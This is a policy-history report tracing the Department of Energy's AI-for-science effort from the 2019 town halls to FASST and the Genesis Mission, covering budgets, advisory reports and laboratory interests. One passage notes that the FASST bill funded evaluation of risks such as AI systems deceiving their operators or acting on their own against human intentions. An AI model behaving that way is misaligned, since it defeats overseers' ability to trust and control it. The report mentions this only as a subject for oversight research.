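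DOE still wants models made for science. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, listed them among its most important measures of success, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). The department's *Models team fact sheet* calls joint design with US industry "a core tenet" of the work. Stevens had also mentioned partnership in 2023, but with the laboratories as a primary developer, and companies now do a larger share of the model building than he described.

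### The same case before other audiences

Before the first town hall in 2019, Stevens gave a keynote that was mainly an invitation to take part. The Department of Energy slides end with "Come to a Townhall and tell us what you need!" He presented AI as a set of methods for particular jobs, such as predicting the properties of materials or reconstructing X-ray images, and showed examples from his own field, cancer research. He recalled Argonne's long history in automated theorem proving, a branch of AI that works with explicit logical rules. He hoped that future systems would learn from both written theory and data.

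He was already predicting that within ten years models would begin to replace data and some experiments, AI would pursue many questions semi-autonomously, and it would start contributing to new theories. In April 2020 the same list appeared, almost word for word, in a briefing headed "What's Next After Exascale" for federal computing staff. The six laboratory managers who led the 2020 report are all named on the Department of Energy (DOE) slides. For this audience, the organizers added that industry was working on AI products and universities on basic research and education, while DOE would apply AI to science, energy and national security.

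By 2023 that division no longer held, because companies had produced a general tool that scientists could use. That October, Pruet of Los Alamos briefed the committee of outside experts that advises DOE on biology. His slides, by Stevens, Carter and colleagues, appear in *AI for Science, Energy and Security* and credit the whole 2023 program committee. They describe foundation models as the closest thing yet to a hint of artificial general intelligence, and quote researchers who had found GPT-4 "knowledgeable, frequently wrong, and interesting to talk to".

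Pruet's slides list risks that the 2020 briefing had left out, including deepfakes, autonomous weapons, new biological agents and faster cyberwarfare. The slides present these risks as a reason for DOE to lead, as the 2023 report did. They were only lightly adapted for biologists. None of the nine examples of transformative uses comes from biology, although proteins and biosecurity appear elsewhere in the slides. The examples include fusion control, particle detectors and modernizing nuclear weapons, which suggests that the organizers used much the same presentation for every audience.

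The largest technical change was in the number of models. Around the time of the first town hall, Stevens spoke of the need to "keep track of thousands of models", according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Artificial intelligence transforming science improving lives*. AIwire's *The Future of AI in Science* (2024) reported that in May 2024 he told a supercomputing conference to think of one broad model for each of the six AI approaches in the 2023 report: "Not many models, not tiny models, not one model for every data set."

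That change greatly strengthened the case for large machines. Stevens said that training a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 20 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) would take several months on a 10-exaflop computer. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^12 parameters × (2 × 10^13) tokens = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

At 10^19 operations a second, that would take about 139 days, and longer in practice because computers rarely run at full speed. Small models would not need a machine of that size for so long.

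In that talk, he also said he had asked GPT-4 to write a program that solves equations for how charge moves in semiconductors. The program ran and produced answers, and he asked the audience who could verify them. The same question applies to a model that DOE builds.

A month later, in AIwire's interview *Argonne's Rick Stevens on Energy, AI, and a New Kind of Science*, Stevens was more relaxed when asked about using AI in places such as nuclear reactors. He said that people make mistakes too, and that complex systems already need ways to catch them. He compared AI to a baseball player who hits many home runs but often strikes out, and wanted systems that could estimate how likely they were to be wrong. In the Senate he had used the need for high accuracy as a reason to go beyond commercial AI, but in the interview he treated errors as something every system would have to manage. The later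 position is more realistic, though it gives DOE less basis for claiming that its AI needs to be different.

Stevens adapted his examples to the subject of that interview, describing a model that would know everything about power grids and others that could help with reactor licensing. By September 2024 his presentation had also become more political. *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, his slide deck for a meeting of supercomputer users, covers the Senate hearing, a White House order and a bill to fund DOE's AI work before the technology. One slide distinguishes the program from "good old-fashioned AI", the rule-based tradition he had celebrated at Argonne five years earlier.

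The organizers argued throughout that DOE's combination of computers, data, facilities and staff made it the right home for the program. Stevens also kept comparing the program to the Manhattan Project. In 2023 he focused on scale and investment, but in a later interview, GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, he compared the two projects' urgency, citing global competition and the pace of AI.

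The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the newest projects as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", which is very close to the phrase about superintelligence he had used before the Senate three years earlier. The similarity does not establish that DOE took the term from him.

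## What advisory committees, budgets and programs took up

Within a year of the last 2019 workshop, a group of outside advisers recommended a ten-year AI program to DOE. In 2023 the department asked Congress for FASST, which would have been several times larger, but Congress never passed the bill to authorize it. DOE has led the Genesis Mission since November 2025. The workshop organizers' influence on the advisers and on FASST is well documented, but their influence on Genesis is harder to trace because the main evidence is that some of the same people work on it.

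### The advisory committee's report

The director of the Office of Science requested the study in a letter to ASCAC, the office's computing advisers. He asked them to assess what AI could do for the office's research and to suggest strategies, and warned that the technical side might prove harder than people expected. ASCAC set up a 14-member subcommittee under Tony Hey, chief data scientist at a British research council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory.

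The town hall organizers spoke at the first meeting of Hey's subcommittee in February 2020, as did speakers from Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft (Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, 2020). The subcommittee also heard from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health, a drug company and two chipmakers. The town halls were one source among many, but an important one. The subcommittee described them in the executive summary of its draft final report that September and wrote that the town hall report and others "make a compelling case" for a large expansion of research.

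None of the six leaders of the 2020 report sat on the subcommittee. Most members came from universities, and only one, Kerstin Kleese van Dam of Brookhaven, was listed as working at a DOE national laboratory. But Hey thanked Stevens and one researcher each from Oak Ridge and Berkeley for "helpful discussions." The subcommittee was reasonably independent of the report's leaders but less so of DOE, which had asked how to pursue AI, not whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

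Hey's subcommittee recommended a ten-year initiative with funding on the scale of the exascale program. Researchers would first settle on the grand challenges and the tools they needed, and larger teams would then develop and deploy those tools. The subcommittee thought commercial AI was not enough, because scientific data is often sparse, unlabeled and expensive to collect, and scientists need to know how uncertain a result is. It also wrote that no agency other than the Energy Department had the breadth or the recent experience with large projects to do the job.

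All this was close to the organizers' case, but Hey's group differed on some points. It called NSF the lead agency for fundamental AI research. It wanted an international effort on software because it thought the task too large "for any one country to undertake on its own", whereas Stevens later stressed competition when he spoke to the Senate. It also urged DOE to reinvest in basic mathematics and computer science. It credited the idea of a major initiative to a recent report by the president's council of science advisers, so the town halls were not the only way the proposal reached the department.

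### FASST

David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy, gave the clearest official account of the workshops' influence. In Rev's transcript of the September 2023 Senate hearing, he says that five years of work with outside groups and experts had culminated in the 2023 report. "We have translated this feedback into a specific proposal," he told the senators, and named FASST. In his written testimony, *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (Turk, 2023), he called the report a "vision and blueprint" but did not name FASST.

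The Federation of American Scientists described the proposal that month as a "multi-billion-dollar annual program" across the Office of Science, NNSA and the department's energy technology offices. The 2023 report covered the same parts of the department.

In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024) to authorize FASST. The bill set funding at $2.4 billion a year for five years. The total of $12 billion was nearly seven times the $1.8 billion cost of the exascale program. The bill would have required the energy secretary to write a strategic plan "consistent with" the 2023 report, which six laboratory managers had overseen, and a later laboratory report on AI for energy.

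The bill's drafters also adopted several of the report's technical ideas, including foundation models, inverse design and self-driving laboratories. The bill provided for research on alignment, as Stevens had wanted, and a program to evaluate risks such as AI systems deceiving their operators or acting on their own against human intentions. The department would have had three years to develop the models, but the bill as introduced set no deadline for the risk evaluations and did not require the department to finish them before deploying a model.

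DOE published its road map for FASST six days after the bill appeared. The department's goal, as Utility Dive quoted it, was to "build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems." Dabbs (2024) pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that the plan depended on money from Congress. The bill would only have authorized the spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in separate appropriations laws.

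At a second hearing, in September 2024, a DOE official still called FASST "proposed." Manchin's committee sent a rewritten bill to the full Senate on November 21, according to a later U.S. Senate print, but the bill went no further. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct in the entry *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). A House bill with the same name would have provided $300 million a year, an eighth of the Senate figure. AGORA also lists that bill as defunct.

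### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, with the stated goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as "building the world's most powerful scientific platform," which is close to DOE's earlier wording for FASST. The resemblance suggests some continuity inside the department, although agencies readily use phrases like that.

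The staffing of Genesis is better evidence of a link to the 2023 report. Stevens and four others from the report's title page hold formal roles on the program's leadership team, so they are now in a position to carry out parts of the report. Their roles do not show that the White House started Genesis because of it.

Both plans rest on DOE's computers, data and experimental facilities, and both involve building AI models for science. They differ more in how they divide the work. The 2023 organizers preferred large campaigns to small teams, whereas DOE announced nearly 300 projects at once in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The funding call was for $293 million, according to Liu's *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026). If DOE spent all of that on the first projects, they would get about $1 million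 each on average. That is much closer to the "many thousands of small teams" that the organizers had considered in 2019, though a shared platform could let small teams use tools they could not build themselves.

Genesis also involves companies and agencies outside DOE. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported in July that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion. By late November about 15 agencies had joined, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies had pledged $2.5 billion, and the program's industry consortium had grown from about 40 organizations in July to around 70.

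The White House requested $1.2 billion for DOE's new AI and quantum office for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. Senate appropriators have since drafted a bill that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, roughly a fifth of what FASST would have received each year. For now, DOE is running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

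| Proposal | Amount per year | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate FASST bill, as introduced in July 2024 | $2.4 billion | Defunct |
| House bill, September 2024 | $300 million | Defunct |
| White House request for the AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers |
| Senate draft for Genesis work, fiscal 2027 | Up to about $467.8 million | Awaiting a final agreement |

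Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs Genesis, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the program's impact. He called Genesis a "decade-long endeavor" that could not reach the scale he wanted "without Congress making it their own."

### Other reasons for the government's interest

DOE had reasons to pursue AI before the organizers held their first workshop in July 2019. Its computing research office had produced a report on machine learning for science in January 2018, and in February 2019 Trump signed an executive order making AI research a priority for federal agencies. The order helps explain why DOE wanted ideas about AI that year, but because it applied to every agency, it does not explain why the advisers proposed a ten-year project the size of the exascale program.

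A better explanation is that the exascale program was due to finish within a few years and the organizers were openly looking for the next big project. Hey's subcommittee borrowed the program's structure as well as its scale, and cited the laboratories' experience of running it as a reason to choose DOE.

ChatGPT came too late to influence the 2020 recommendation, but it probably helped FASST. Turk said in his written testimony that powerful language models on public websites had revealed "a pressing need" to understand what such systems could do. Manchin also brought up ChatGPT and compared it with a chatbot that the Chinese company Baidu had released the week before. The sudden public interest may also be one reason DOE's supporters in Congress felt able to propose so much more than the exascale program had cost.

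Both administrations invoked competition with China. In 2023 Manchin contrasted the $26 billion forecast for China with about $3.3 billion a year in current US government spending. At the September 2024 hearing he had a chart on which China accounted for 37 percent of high-quality research papers on AI and the United States for 13 percent. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures, who also testified, quoted a Chinese five-year plan that named Argonne, Los Alamos and Berkeley as models to copy. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources published the transcript as *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). Liu reported that the Trump administration presented Genesis as part of the same competition.

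Fear of falling behind China is a reason to spend more on AI, but Congress could have given that money to universities or NSF. The organizers and DOE officials made the argument for spending it at the national laboratories.

The change of administration accounts for some of the differences between FASST and Genesis. Turk had linked AI to clean energy and climate change. The Trump administration's 2027 budget request would close a DOE facility that measures atmospheric radiation, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Hey's subcommittee had named such facilities among those whose data AI could help scientists use. But the new president kept the program at DOE, and several people from the 2023 report now help lead it, so the laboratories and the department's staff probably carried part of the earlier plan over into the new administration.

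### Laboratories asking for laboratory programs

The laboratories stood to gain directly from the programs they were proposing. The Senate bill as introduced called for at least eight research centers, each receiving at least $30 million a year, for a total of at least $240 million a year. Only national laboratories could apply to run them. The bill would also have required DOE to hire and train at least 500 new researchers. Stevens said that FASST would need "on the order of 2,000 more staff," according to SIIA (2024), a software industry association.

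Some of the program's other supporters had a commercial interest. AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron signed a letter backing the bill. Their products include the processors, memory and complete systems that a large computing program has to buy.

The laboratories reply that they have the equipment and the people. Turk said in 2023 that DOE operated four of the world's ten fastest publicly ranked supercomputers and 34 facilities for outside scientists. He added that other agencies also use the laboratories, which "don't just work for the Department of Energy" (Nextgov, *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach*).

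In September 2024 Manchin asked whether Congress had been paying NSF to recreate what the laboratories already did. Helena Fu, who ran DOE's office for emerging technologies, called the two agencies' roles "very, very complementary." She said NSF trains people and funds research around the country, while DOE uses large teams on problems that need them. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge agreed, as did Kaushik, who did not work for a laboratory.

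The reply is persuasive about who should run classified AI or connect AI to a particle accelerator, but much less helpful in deciding how large the program should be. Having the best equipment for the work does not show that the work is worth $2.4 billion a year, and none of the main advocates was well placed to judge that impartially. The 2020 subcommittee came closest, but its task was to find opportunities and strategies for AI, and it endorsed a budget without comparing it with other uses of the money.

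### The dispute over diverted research money

In late 2025, after Genesis began, DOE announced a new office for AI and quantum technology and another for fusion, both outside the Office of Science. Adrian Cho reported that scientists feared the department would carve them out of the existing office and leave it with the remaining research, and one longtime observer told him, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

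More specific claims appeared in April 2026 on a commercial website about research grants. Almeida (2026) wrote that DOE was moving money to Genesis internally, so nuclear physicists at the laboratories were facing cuts of roughly a third even though Congress had kept the Office of Science's budget fairly steady. Griffin (2026), in *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, put the transfer at nearly 10 percent of an $8.4 billion budget. That would be about $840 million, almost three times the $293 million available in the first round of grants, so Griffin's figure is hard to accept without evidence of where the rest went.

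The administration's own request for 2027 supports the general concern more firmly. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* gives a total of $8.38 billion for programs under Gil, only $116 million more than in 2026. If that total includes the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office, other programs would lose about $1.1 billion, either through cuts or through work moved to the new office. AIP reported that the request would cut the computing research program by 1 percent, with cuts to both mathematics and computing research. Hey's subcommittee had asked DOE to spend more on those fields as a foundation for AI.

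Gil denies that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, Zhang reported on November 20 in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Three days later, Wilkinson quoted Gil calling for "additional investment" in the program. New money from Congress would let Genesis grow without taking from other research, but if the science budget stays flat, any growth DOE pays for will have to come out of something else it funds.
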